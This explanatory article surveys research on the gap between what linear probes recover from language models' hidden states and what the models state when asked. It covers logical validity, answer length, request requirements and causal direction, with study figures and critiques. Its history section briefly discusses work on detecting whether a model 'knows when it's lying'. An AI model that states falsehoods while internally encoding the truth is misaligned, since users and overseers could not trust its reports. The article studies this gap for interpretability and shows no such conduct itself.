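# The gap between what language models encode and what they report when asked

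## What does it mean for a model to encode something it does not report?

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes long lists of numbers that users never see. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover facts from those lists. The probe is often more accurate than the model's own answers to direct questions about the same facts. This difference in accuracy is called the probe–report gap.

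In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, to check 1,200 logical conclusions. Half were valid, and half had been made invalid by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, but a probe on its internal activations scored a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one in about 96% of comparisons.

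Outsiders can run such a test only if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models with roughly half a billion to 72 billion parameters, not from the strongest commercial systems.

### From text to hidden states to token scores

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts its input into tokens and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. A stack of layers then revises the lists one after another. In Llama 2 7B, for instance, each list holds 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) then works on each token's list separately. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, write the two steps as

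u = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = u + MLP(u)

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model holds for one token after layer ℓ. Both steps add to the list and do not overwrite it, so a hidden state is a running total of everything the layers have contributed so far.

The last token of the prompt matters most because attention at that position can draw on every earlier token, and the model produces the next token from there. The model multiplies the final hidden state at that position by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The model then picks the top-scoring token or samples one according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

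### How a probe works

A linear probe for a yes-or-no attribute computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is a hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. A probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 adjustable values. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the general form for an attribute with several classes as Wh + b, with one row of W per class. For a quantity such as length, researchers leave out σ and fit an ordinary regression.

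To train a probe, a researcher collects items with known labels, runs the model on each, and stores the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The model's weights do not change. The researcher then fits w and b so that p is close to the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights, and tests the probe on items not used for fitting.

The conclusions in the Qwen test come from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30, choosing the layer from the training structures alone. A random split could have put the same argument, in different words, in both the training and test sets. Probes did little better than guessing up to layer 4 but nearly reached their best score by layer 16, which suggests that the model computes the verdict across its layers and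 that the probe is not just picking up words in the input.

A probe's success shows that a simple function can recover the attribute, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) treats this distinction as well established. Surface cues in the text can also inflate the probe's score. A probe's failure doesn't show that the attribute is absent, because a better probe or a different token position might have done better. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) therefore treats a probe's score as a lower bound on what is linearly available.

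Ding and Zhang apply a stricter test before saying that a model "encodes" something. The probe must recover the right answer and give the opposite answer when a minimal change to the question reverses the truth, while comparison probes built from nonsense items or random directions must perform no better than chance. Passing this test does not imply that the model understands anything in the human sense.

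### Three places to read the same attribute

The logit margin is a readout between the hidden state and the reply. If a question allows only YES or NO, the margin is the YES score minus the NO score. A decoder restricted to those two tokens answers YES when the margin is positive and NO when it is negative. The three readouts compare as follows for Qwen3-0.6B on the 1,200 conclusions, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

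| Readout | Access needed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | model weights | 0.964 |
| Logit margin | token scores | 0.887 |
| Stated answer | any user | 0.500 |

The margin was positive on every item, so the model always answered YES. The margin was larger for valid conclusions than for spoiled ones, but the answers did not reflect this difference because they depend only on the margin's sign. The margin in turn depends only on the final hidden state, so each step from hidden state to margin to answer can lose information about validity but cannot add any.

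How much of the encoded information is missing from an answer depends on how narrow the answer is. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed pictures of simple objects to models that take both images and text, and asked for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was present. A probe on the best layer of Qwen3-VL-8B predicted whether the object was large or small with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe given only the YES and NO scores reached 56%, and one given several dozen of the highest token scores reached 81%. A one-word answer about presence can't also report size, so a fair comparison between probe and answer has to ask the model about the same attribute that the probe predicts.

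### The probe–report gap

Ding and Zhang define the gap as

Δ = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the output

with both accuracies taken on the same items. They used 80 questions about short stories that contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the probe recovered the answer that the story supports with accuracy 0.994, while the model's own Yes or No was right half the time. The gap is 0.994 − 0.500 = 0.494, or about 49 percentage points.

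A gap is a net figure, and an invented example makes this plain. Suppose that on 200 items the probe is right on 180 and the model on 130, so that Δ = 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25. The 200 items might divide like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 118 | 62 |
| Probe wrong | 12 | 8 |

The probe succeeds where the model fails on 62 of the 200 items, and the model succeeds where the probe fails on 12. The gap is the difference between these counts, 50 items. The gap could therefore be zero even if the probe and the model disagreed on many items, so some studies also report the counts for all four combinations of success and failure.

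The gap can also be negative. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which of five ingredients, including garlic and butter, the model would leave out of a recipe it had not yet written. The best probe reached 83.8% accuracy. The model's statements of which ingredients it would use matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, a gap of −4 points. A predictor that ignores the dish and always gives the more common outcome for each ingredient scored 77.4%, which makes both figures less impressive.

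The probe and the stated answer also need to be scored with the same measure, because subtracting an accuracy from an AUC is meaningless. The Qwen probe has an AUC of 0.964 and, at a threshold of p = 0.5, an accuracy of 0.898. The gap between the probe and the stated answer is 0.46 in AUC and 0.40 in accuracy.

### Facts about the input, the coming answer and the present state

Researchers use the same tools to study attributes that have little in common, so a result about one attribute provides little evidence about the others.

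A fact about the input can be determined from the text the model has just read. Examples include whether a conclusion follows from its premises and which of two numbers is larger. *Structured but Silent* (2026) studies another example, the capabilities that a request calls for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got 94% of items fully right, compared with 68% for the model's own answers. Anyone with the same text could in principle work these facts out, so a gap between probes and answers concerns how well the model reports what it has taken in, not its self-knowledge.

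A fact about the coming answer does not exist until the model has answered. To get labels, the researcher lets the model reply and then records, for example, how many tokens the reply contained, whether it was correct, or which ingredients it left out. Two models can have different true labels for the same prompt. A model's self-report about a reply it has not yet produced is a self-prediction.

A model may also encode facts about its own present state without reporting them. In activation injection, an experimenter adds a chosen vector to the model's hidden states while keeping the input text the same, then asks the model whether anything has changed. The experimenter knows the correct answer from having made the change, and the prompt doesn't reveal it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* trains a probe to detect such interventions and divides the model's score by the probe's, rather than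 subtracting one from the other. It excludes cases where the probe detects almost nothing, because the model may then have had nothing to report.

It is easy to confuse what a model encodes about its input with what it encodes about its coming answer. Given a mathematics problem, for example, a model may encode whether the problem is solvable and also whether it will call the problem solvable. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained a separate probe for each and found both in the hidden states, along distinct directions. In every model tested, the coming answer was easier to recover than whether the problem was solvable. A probe that seems to track the truth could therefore be tracking the coming answer wherever the two agree.

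The distinction also determines what counts as privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model can use and an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. An accurate report about an injected vector might be evidence of such access, unlike an accurate report about the input.

### Base models, instruction tuning and LoRA

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a similar result without the second model. Villuri and colleagues point out that training on human preferences rewards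 the model's answers but does not directly supervise its hidden states. Tuning is therefore a plausible cause of the gap, and researchers can test this when a developer has released both the base and tuned versions of a model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a much lighter kind of training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix W and learn a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

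output = Wx + BAx

B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so each has 65,536 entries. Together they have 131,072, or 1/128 (0.78%) of the full matrix. The rank also limits what the correction can do. A computes 16 weighted sums of the incoming numbers, each with the same form as a linear probe before σ is applied, and B writes the results back along at most 16 directions.

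This makes LoRA attractive for elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting or light training. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for practitioners, Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. LoRA can therefore also teach a model new abilities. So if a LoRA makes a model report what a probe could already recover, the small size of the change is not enough to show that the model had the ability before training.

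### Measures

- Accuracy is the share of items with the right label. Where one label is much commoner than the other, always guessing it already scores well.
- AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A model that gives every item the same answer gets 0.5.
- Rank correlation measures whether two lists put the same items in the same order, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical order).
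- Mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and true values, in the units of the quantity. Predictions that are all exactly twice too large have a perfect rank correlation and a large error.
- Calibration error is the average distance between stated confidence and actual success. A model that claims 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time is off by 30 points.

### History: the claim that models know more than they say

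The modern form of the claim goes back to Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted a way to recover the truth without any labels, for cases where people cannot check the answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes each question out twice, once with the answer Yes and once with No. It subtracts the average hidden state of each group, so that the word itself does not give the game away, and then looks for a probe that minimises

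[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term asks the two probabilities to add up to one. The second rules out the lazy solution in which both equal 0.5.

Across ten datasets and five models, all now several generations old, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment that balanced Yes and No. These averages leave out a sixth model, which had trained on most of the datasets. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7% on the same tests, so the gap between probe and answers was 4 points for the original method and 16.5 for the labeled probe.

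In the more striking test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed at about 83%. They noted that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from the model repeating falsehoods while still registering the truth. They did not test models that lie on purpose.

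In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, each labeled true or false. They trained a small neural network to classify the sentences from a model's hidden states on five topics, then tested it on the sixth. At the best of five layers, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. OPT's own judgments, prompted with a few examples, averaged 54%, which is 17 points lower than the classifier. They did not test Llama 2's own judgments, so the better-known 83% figure can't be compared with what that model reports. On 245 sentences that OPT had generated, the classifier reached at most 64% accuracy before they adjusted its threshold.

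Linear probes soon replaced the small network, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) took the results as compelling evidence that models represent truthfulness along a line in their hidden states. Others doubted that the probes had found truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. By 2026, Villuri and colleagues treated the general claim as commonplace and asked how much of the gap needs access to hidden states.

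## How well can a model predict the answer it is about to give?

Before a model writes the first word of an answer, its hidden states contain information about the whole answer, such as its length. Researchers have studied length more than most other such attributes, partly because predicting it well saves computation. Companies run requests through a model in batches, and the short answers in a batch have to wait for the long ones.

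Probes predict the length of a model's answer much better than a constant guess does, but their predictions are far from exact. In a direct comparison from 2025, models that had to state the length themselves did much worse than probes. But that comparison has several weaknesses, and in a 2026 study of AI agents, a newer model's own estimates were nearly as accurate as predictions made from its hidden states.

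### Predicting six attributes from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested how much of a response a probe can predict before the model starts writing. For each prompt x, they let the model write a response y by greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token and so gives the same response every time. They then applied an attribute rule g to the response. For length, g(y) is simply the number of tokens in y. Finally, they trained a probe h to predict that result from H(x), the hidden states at the end of the prompt:

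h(H(x)) → g(y)

If the probe beats chance, the researchers conclude that the model plans its response. They chose attributes that the first token alone does not determine, since a probe could otherwise succeed by predicting just that token.

| Attribute | The model's task | g(y) |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Answer an ordinary chat request | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a mathematics problem in numbered steps | Number of steps |
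| Character choice | Continue a story by introducing an animal | Which of four animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | Which of five options |
| Answer confidence | Analyse a hard question, then choose an option | Whether the choice is correct |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then take a position on it | Whether the position matches the truth |

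The name "answer confidence" is misleading, because the label records whether the answer was correct and not how confident the model was.

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, so they could pick up somewhat more than a linear probe can. Dong and colleagues tested the base and tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. For each version, they tried every layer and eleven probe sizes, and reported test scores for the best combination.

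Predicted length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values for the tuned models, and more weakly but still positively for the base models. On the other four attributes, probes did better than guessing for both kinds of model. The base models had worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models did not, so tuning is not the only difference between them.

Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another for the same task, but with lower accuracy. For example, a probe for reasoning steps trained on grade-school problems also worked on competition mathematics. Length and number of steps were easiest to recover from the middle layers, and the choice of animal or option from the later ones. In a separate comparison of tuned models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models had better probe scores within a family, but a larger model from one family did not reliably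 score better than a smaller one from another.

The term "planning" may overstate these results. A hidden state that represents a question's topic and type helps to predict the answer's length, even if it contains no plan for the answer. For example, a question about the capital of France usually gets a shorter answer than one about the history of the French Revolution, and anyone can tell that from the questions alone. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information they recover influences what the model writes.

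### Asking for the length in tokens

Dong and colleagues then asked whether the models could state what the probes recovered. They tested only response length, on prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chat requests. They told the tuned models to "Estimate your answer length in tokens" and "then provide your answer". They gave the base models a few examples with the length of each answer filled in.

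The rank correlation between stated and actual length was close to zero for the base models and only slightly higher for most of the tuned models. The probes did much better than either group. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about the coming response than they can explicitly access while generating it.

Dong and colleagues asked the model to estimate the length of its answer and then give the answer, but they scored the estimate against an answer the model had given earlier to the request alone. Asking for an estimate may change how long the answer is. If it does, a model could predict the length of its next answer well and still get a poor score.

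An older experiment shows how much this can matter. In *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2023) asked several models to estimate how many words they would write in response to each of 175 instructions, and then to respond. They compared each estimate with the answer that followed it and with the answer the model gave when it wasn't asked for an estimate.

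| Model | Error against the answer that followed (words) | Error against the plain answer (words) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 | 100 |
| Claude | 37 | 63 |
| ChatGPT | 51 | 89 |
| Vicuna-13B | 94 | 92 |
| Vicuna-7B | 123 | 122 |

GPT-4's error was more than four times as large against the plain answer. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the estimate's effect on the answer. A model that has just written "60 words" can treat the number as a limit and write to fit it. If so, the low error in the first column partly measures how well a model keeps to a number. The second column removes that effect, but it compares the estimate for one answer with the length of a different answer.

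For the two Vicuna models the choice made almost no difference, and Zheng and colleagues observed that the models' own estimates had almost no effect on their answers. The tuned models in the 2025 test were about the same size, so the mismatch between prompts may explain only a small part of their poor scores. But they were also newer and better at following instructions, so the comparison is uncertain.

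A differently worded question would avoid much of the problem. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which evaluates how well models can describe themselves, asks a model to name the first, second or third word it would output "when answering this question normally". The model gives only its prediction, and the researchers compare it with the answer from a separate, plain run. The question specifies which answer they will use for scoring, and the model can't tailor that answer to match its prediction. The same wording would work for predictions of length.

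Asking for the estimate in tokens is another difficulty. Users and training texts usually give lengths in words, and Zheng and colleagues found that models estimate words more reliably than tokens. The unit matters less when estimates are scored by rank correlation, which would hardly change if a model counted words and called them tokens. A more serious problem arises if the unfamiliar unit leads a model to give the same round number for most prompts, because those prompts then can't be ranked by estimated length.

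The probe also had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples of the model's own answers, while the tuned models had to estimate without examples. When Zheng and colleagues used LoRA to train Vicuna-7B on such examples, the error in its stated lengths fell by two thirds, to below that of a predictor trained on its hidden states.

The probes have another advantage, which is described only in the appendix of the 2025 paper. To enlarge their datasets, Dong and colleagues cut responses off at random points, took the hidden states at the cut, and computed new labels from there. A probe applied partway through a response has evidence that a model lacks when it must estimate before writing. For length, they do not give separate scores for hidden states at the end of the prompt and those partway through the response, so some of the gap may come from these easier examples.

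They also had no self-reports for the other five attributes, although it would be easy to ask a model which animal it will introduce, or which option it will choose after explaining itself. The result on length alone cannot show whether those reports would also be less accurate than the probes.

### How much of the length is predictable at all

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) measured the probe's predictions more carefully, but did not ask any model for its own estimate. They used linear probes that read all layers at once on tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. Two of their seven datasets were artificial tasks, counting up to a number and counting down from it, where the prompt fixes the answer's length. The other five contained mathematics problems, knowledge questions and long reasoning tasks.

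At the end of the prompt, the probe had a smaller error than a constant guess for every combination of model and dataset tested. When Llama counted down from a number, the probe's average error was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for the constant guess. The advantage was smaller on the five natural datasets, where the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the constant guess's.

They examined one case in more detail, Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

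| Predictor of answer length | Average error (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Always guess the median length | 58.7 |
| Regression on the prompt's length and words | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the hidden states | 42.3 |
| Spread among repeated answers to one prompt | 30.0 to 34.8 |

The last row shows how accurate a prediction from the prompt alone could be at best. The model picked its tokens partly at random, so the same problem produced answers of different lengths. Merzouk and colleagues had it answer each of 1,319 problems ten times. On average, an answer's length differed by 34.8 tokens from the median of the other nine and by 30.0 tokens from the median of all ten. The second figure is slightly too low because each answer is included in the median it is compared with, and the true spread lies between the two.

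Therefore, 30 to 35 of the constant guess's 58.7 tokens of error are unpredictable. Using the prompt's words and length removes 8.2 tokens of error, and adding the hidden states removes another 8.2. The probe misses the remaining error of roughly 8 to 12 tokens, which is predictable in principle. It recovers between 57% and 69% of what can be predicted, depending on which estimate of the spread one uses.

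A predictor using only simple properties of the question, with no access to the model, thus achieved half of the probe's improvement over a constant guess. A more capable predictor might achieve more than half from the text alone. Dong and colleagues report no such baseline for length, so their correlations don't distinguish information about the model's coming answer from information about the kind of question it received.

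The figures also provide benchmarks for a self-report. If Llama stated the length of its GSM8K answers with an average error of 50 tokens, it would do about as well as a regression that uses only the question. Its error would have to be close to 42 tokens before we could say that it reports what the probe recovers.

The results apply only to answers that ended on their own, because Merzouk and colleagues stopped generation at 1,024 tokens and discarded any answer that reached the limit. This removed less than 1% of Llama's GSM8K answers but about a third of its answers on the long reasoning tasks, so the probe's ability to predict very long answers remains untested.

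### Revising the estimate while writing

Merzouk and colleagues trained another probe to predict how many tokens remain at every point in an answer. They compared it with a countdown that takes the estimate made at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. For Llama on GSM8K, the countdown was off by 44.0 tokens on average and the new probe by 36.6. The new probe's average error was lower by more than a token in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. In those cases, the hidden states gain information about the remaining length as the answer develops.

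The probe's estimate can rise as well as fall, unlike a countdown. Merzouk and colleagues looked for rises at the word "Wait", with which models often begin to correct themselves. They used Qwen3-4B because the larger models made too few mistakes on GSM8K. Llama never wrote "Wait" in 1,313 answers, while Qwen3-4B wrote it 55 times in 1,287. The estimate rose by 73 tokens on average at these points and fell by 0.7 at comparable points elsewhere.

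The jump might mean that the model encodes that more work is coming. It might also come from the word "Wait" alone, since a lot of text tends to follow it and a probe can learn to raise its estimate wherever it occurs. The comparison does not rule this out. The estimates were also poor in these answers, nearly all of which were in the quarter of answers with the largest errors. In one example, the estimate jumped from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained.

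To test whether the direction the probe found affects the model's behaviour, Merzouk and colleagues added it to Llama's hidden states at layer 24 while the model answered. Pushing the states one way shortened the average answer from 227 tokens to 155, and pushing them the other way lengthened it to 283. At layers 8 and 16 the results were erratic, and even a moderate push at layer 16 made two thirds of the answers run to the token limit.

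Pushing along this direction can therefore change the length, but that doesn't show that the model uses the direction when nobody interferes. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 after seeing the results for all three layers, and they did not try random directions of the same size, which might also change the length. They avoid the word "plan" for these reasons.

In another kind of model, a forecast of length is part of the normal output. A text-diffusion model drafts all positions of a response at once and refines them over several steps, filling unused positions at the end with padding. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) uses the probability of padding at each position to calculate an expected length:

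expected length = sum over positions of (1 − probability of padding)

In one example, the first draft gave a good estimate of the final length of 50 tokens, although the model had not yet settled on the words. Getting this estimate doesn't require a trained probe. An ordinary language model scores only the next token and has no comparable output for length.

### Training a model to keep to a length

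A user who asks for 300 words needs a model that can hit a target, which is a different skill from forecasting the length of a free answer. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to do this. The models wrote responses to requests with a target of c words, and a response of L words earned the reward

max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

A response of 240 words to a request for 300 scores 0.8. The researchers also had the models count the words in their own finished responses, with the true count as the correct answer. They trained the models on both tasks, phasing out the counting towards the end.

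On a test of length instructions, the original Qwen2.5-7B missed the target by 31% on average. Training on the reward alone reduced this to 17%, and the combined method reduced it to 11%.

Counting practice alone hardly improved how well the models followed length instructions. On a 100-point scale, Qwen2.5-3B went from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama-3.2-3B from 40.9 to 40.7. But when reward training followed the counting practice, the models scored about 4 points higher on average than with reward training alone. Learning to measure the length of a finished text apparently made it easier for the models to learn to control length.

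Zhang and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict a response's final length from the hidden state at its first token. The probes did best on the model trained with the combined method, which the researchers take as a sign of better planning. A simpler explanation is that the trained model keeps closer to the target lengths stated in the prompts, so a probe that merely recovers the target would predict that model's response length better than the original model's, even if planning had not changed. The test also used only 100 prompts.

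### Newer models and their own estimates

By 2026 the practical question had shifted from single answers to agents, which call a model many times during a task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, how many tokens they would use to fix each of 500 real software problems. The models could inspect the code and run commands before estimating.

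The correlation between estimated and actual token use was at most 0.39, for the output tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model underestimated its use, and the error was worst for input tokens, because an agent rereads its growing history at each step. Some of this error is unavoidable, as it was for the GSM8K answers, because token use varies between runs of the same model on the same problem. The highest total among four runs was about twice the lowest. Bai and colleagues found that self-prediction is weak, but they did not train probes, so their results don't show whether the hidden states contain a better estimate.

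A comparison with hidden states appears in Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*. Their predictor combines the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens and gives more weight to tokens where the model is unsure what comes next. If Hᵢ is that uncertainty (entropy) at token i, the weight is

wᵢ = exp(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Hⱼ)

On Qwen2.5-7B, the predictor's average error was 103 tokens. A version that used only the last token of the prompt had an average error of 127 tokens, and one that weighted all tokens equally had an average error of 155. The measured size of the gap between what a probe finds and what a model reports therefore depends partly on how the researcher builds the probe.

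Xie and colleagues also list a method based on stated lengths, with an error of 302 tokens for the same model. Despite the large gap, this is not a test of self-report, because they describe the method as prompting or training a Vicuna model, which means Vicuna was estimating the length of Qwen's answers. Their table also gives an identical error of 197.87 for three models in one scenario, which suggests a copying mistake.

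*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. It adapts Bai and colleagues' self-prediction method and Xie and colleagues' predictor to the same agent tasks, along with TRAIL, an earlier predictor that trains a small network on hidden states. The researchers ran Qwen3.8-27B on their own machines, so for that model the predictors could use the hidden states of the agent's own model. The table gives the average error in tokens when the agents fixed software problems (SWE-bench) and answered questions by searching (Search-R1).

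| Task and target | Xie and colleagues | TRAIL | Model's own estimate | TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, whole task | 209,000 | 232,000 | 221,000 | 192,000 |
| SWE-bench, next call | 102.9 | 109.0 | 105.5 | 87.0 |
| Search-R1, whole task | 49,800 | 53,500 | 51,000 | 39,000 |
| Search-R1, next call | 71.4 | 65.9 | 76.1 | 56.7 |

In three of the four rows, the model's own estimate is more accurate than one hidden-state predictor and less accurate than the other. It is worse than both only for single calls in the search task. The rows for the next call are most similar to the earlier tests of answer length, because the model already has its full input and only the reply is uncertain. On the software tasks, the better hidden-state predictor was more accurate than the model's own estimate by less than 3 tokens.

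GPT-5.4's own estimates for whole software tasks were more accurate than those of both predictors, with an error of 152,000 tokens compared with 161,000 and 165,000. This result has less bearing on the gap because GPT-5.4's hidden states are not public, and Ouyang and colleagues had to use another model's instead.

The near tie for Qwen3.8-27B could mean that newer models report the length of their upcoming output better than the small models of 2025 did, or that the hidden-state predictors were weak. TokenCast, the researchers' own method, uses decision trees on information such as the length of the input and the steps so far. It beat both hidden-state predictors in every row for this model, so they missed available information. For whole tasks, much of the token use also depends on search results and program output that don't exist yet when the forecast is made, so neither a probe nor a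 self-report can recover them.

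## What else do models encode more accurately than they state?

Probes are also more accurate than models' own answers about attributes unrelated to length, such as which of two numbers is larger, what a request requires, the direction of causation in a short story, and which answer to a factual question is right. Of four studies on the last three attributes, only the one on requests also trained classifiers on the text alone. Those classifiers also beat the models' own answers, which means that much of the gap in that study doesn't depend on information found only in the hidden states.

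### What a request requires

Before an AI agent chooses a tool, it has to work out what kind of help the request calls for. *Structured but Silent* sorts requests along three axes, each with two values:

- Source. A request is "available" if the text or stable common knowledge supplies everything needed, and "external" if the assistant must look something up.
- Transformation. A request is "retrieve-only" if a single lookup answers it, and "transform" if it needs arithmetic, counting, ranking, comparison or a condition.
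- World effect. A request is "observe" if it only asks for information, and "mutate" if it changes something, for example by making a booking or a payment.

The three axes give eight classes. Some of the examples here are shortened.

| Source | Transformation | World effect | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Retrieve-only | Observe | Which chemical element has the symbol Fe? |
| Available | Transform | Observe | How many stamps are in four books of 10 and six of 15? |
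| External | Retrieve-only | Observe | What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club? |
| External | Transform | Observe | Which department has the most employees? |
| Available | Retrieve-only | Mutate | Set an alarm for 17:15. |
| Available | Transform | Mutate | Add an 18% tip to my $85 dinner and log the total. |
| External | Retrieve-only | Mutate | Buy a one-way ticket from LA to New York for March 14. |
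| External | Transform | Mutate | Find this month's utility bills and pay the highest first. |

The last request is external because the assistant has to look up the bills, transform because it has to compare the amounts, and mutate because it has to pay one.

The researchers trained linear probes on 1,600 requests, half mainly from existing benchmarks and half from invented scenarios. Each scenario had one request from every class, so the topic did not reveal the class. The 920 test requests included 400 from five subject areas that the training scenarios did not cover. Each axis had its own probe, which used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. To get the models' own answers, the researchers gave them the definitions and four labelled examples, and asked for all three labels. A request counted as correct only if all three labels were right, which had a 12.5% chance of happening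 by guessing.

| | Own answers | Probe | Probe, misleading requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0% | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59.7% | 92.5% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5% | 94.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.4% | 92.5% | 58.2% |
| Best text-only classifier | – | 86.0% | 38.6% |

The text-only classifiers used single words and word pairs, short strings of letters, or sentence embeddings (lists of numbers from a separate model that represent a sentence's meaning). They were trained on the same requests as the probes and scored between 83% and 86%, well above all four models' own answers. Llama's probe scored 26 points higher than its answers. The best text-only classifier scored 18 points higher than those answers, and the hidden states add the other 8.

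The probes and text-only classifiers also learned from 1,600 labels, while each model had only four examples, and some labels follow special rules. Sending $250 to Rachel counts as available because the request names the recipient and the amount, even though the payment goes through an outside system. Booking a hotel in Paris counts as external because the assistant must first search for one. Llama did worst on this axis, with 79% accuracy against the probe's 97%. On world effect, which depends mostly on the verb, the scores were 98% and 99%. Some of Llama's errors may therefore come from misapplying the researchers' definition of "external" rather than from failing to report something it had worked out.

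The misleading requests provide better evidence that the hidden states contain more than surface cues. The wording of each of these 220 requests suggests the wrong label on one axis. For example, one request states how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, then asks for that number. The title wrongly suggests that answering requires a live inventory check. On these requests, the probes' accuracy fell by about a third, while the text-only classifiers' accuracy fell by more than half. The researchers did not report the models' own answers for this set, so we don't know how large the gap between the probes and those answers would be where surface cues help least. They also did not test whether the models use the encoded information when choosing a tool.

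### Which way a cause runs

Ding and Zhang defined the probe–report gap using 80 causal questions from stories that contradict common sense. They tested nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probes recovered the answer supported by the story with 97% to 100% accuracy, while the models' Yes or No answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. The gap was about as large in the biggest model as in most of the smaller ones.

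The probe is unlikely to have simply learned what usually causes what. Ding and Zhang trained it only on stories that agree with common sense, then applied it unchanged to stories that do not. A probe that had learned only the usual causes would have given the wrong answers on the second set.

They paired each question with a counterfactual version that reverses cause and effect. If one prompt asks whether smoking causes cancer, the other asks whether cancer causes smoking. Subtracting one hidden state from the other removes most of what the prompts have in common:

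Δh = h(original) − h(reversed)

They collected these differences across the commonsense pairs and found the direction, v, along which the paired states differ most. For comparison, they built a sham direction the same way from stories about made-up things, and drew other directions at random.

Ding and Zhang then removed v from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Ding and Zhang measured how much the model's next-token probabilities differed between the two versions of a question. Across 30 pairs, removing v reduced the difference by 96%. Removing the sham direction reduced it by 32%, and removing a random direction left it almost unchanged. They conclude that the model uses v when comparing the two questions.

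This result is weaker than it looks. They removed v at layer 27, the model's last, and the next-token probabilities depend directly on the state leaving that layer. The paired states differ most along v, so removing it should make the two outputs more alike whatever v represents. Removing a random direction would rarely have that effect, so the sham is a more informative comparison than a random direction.

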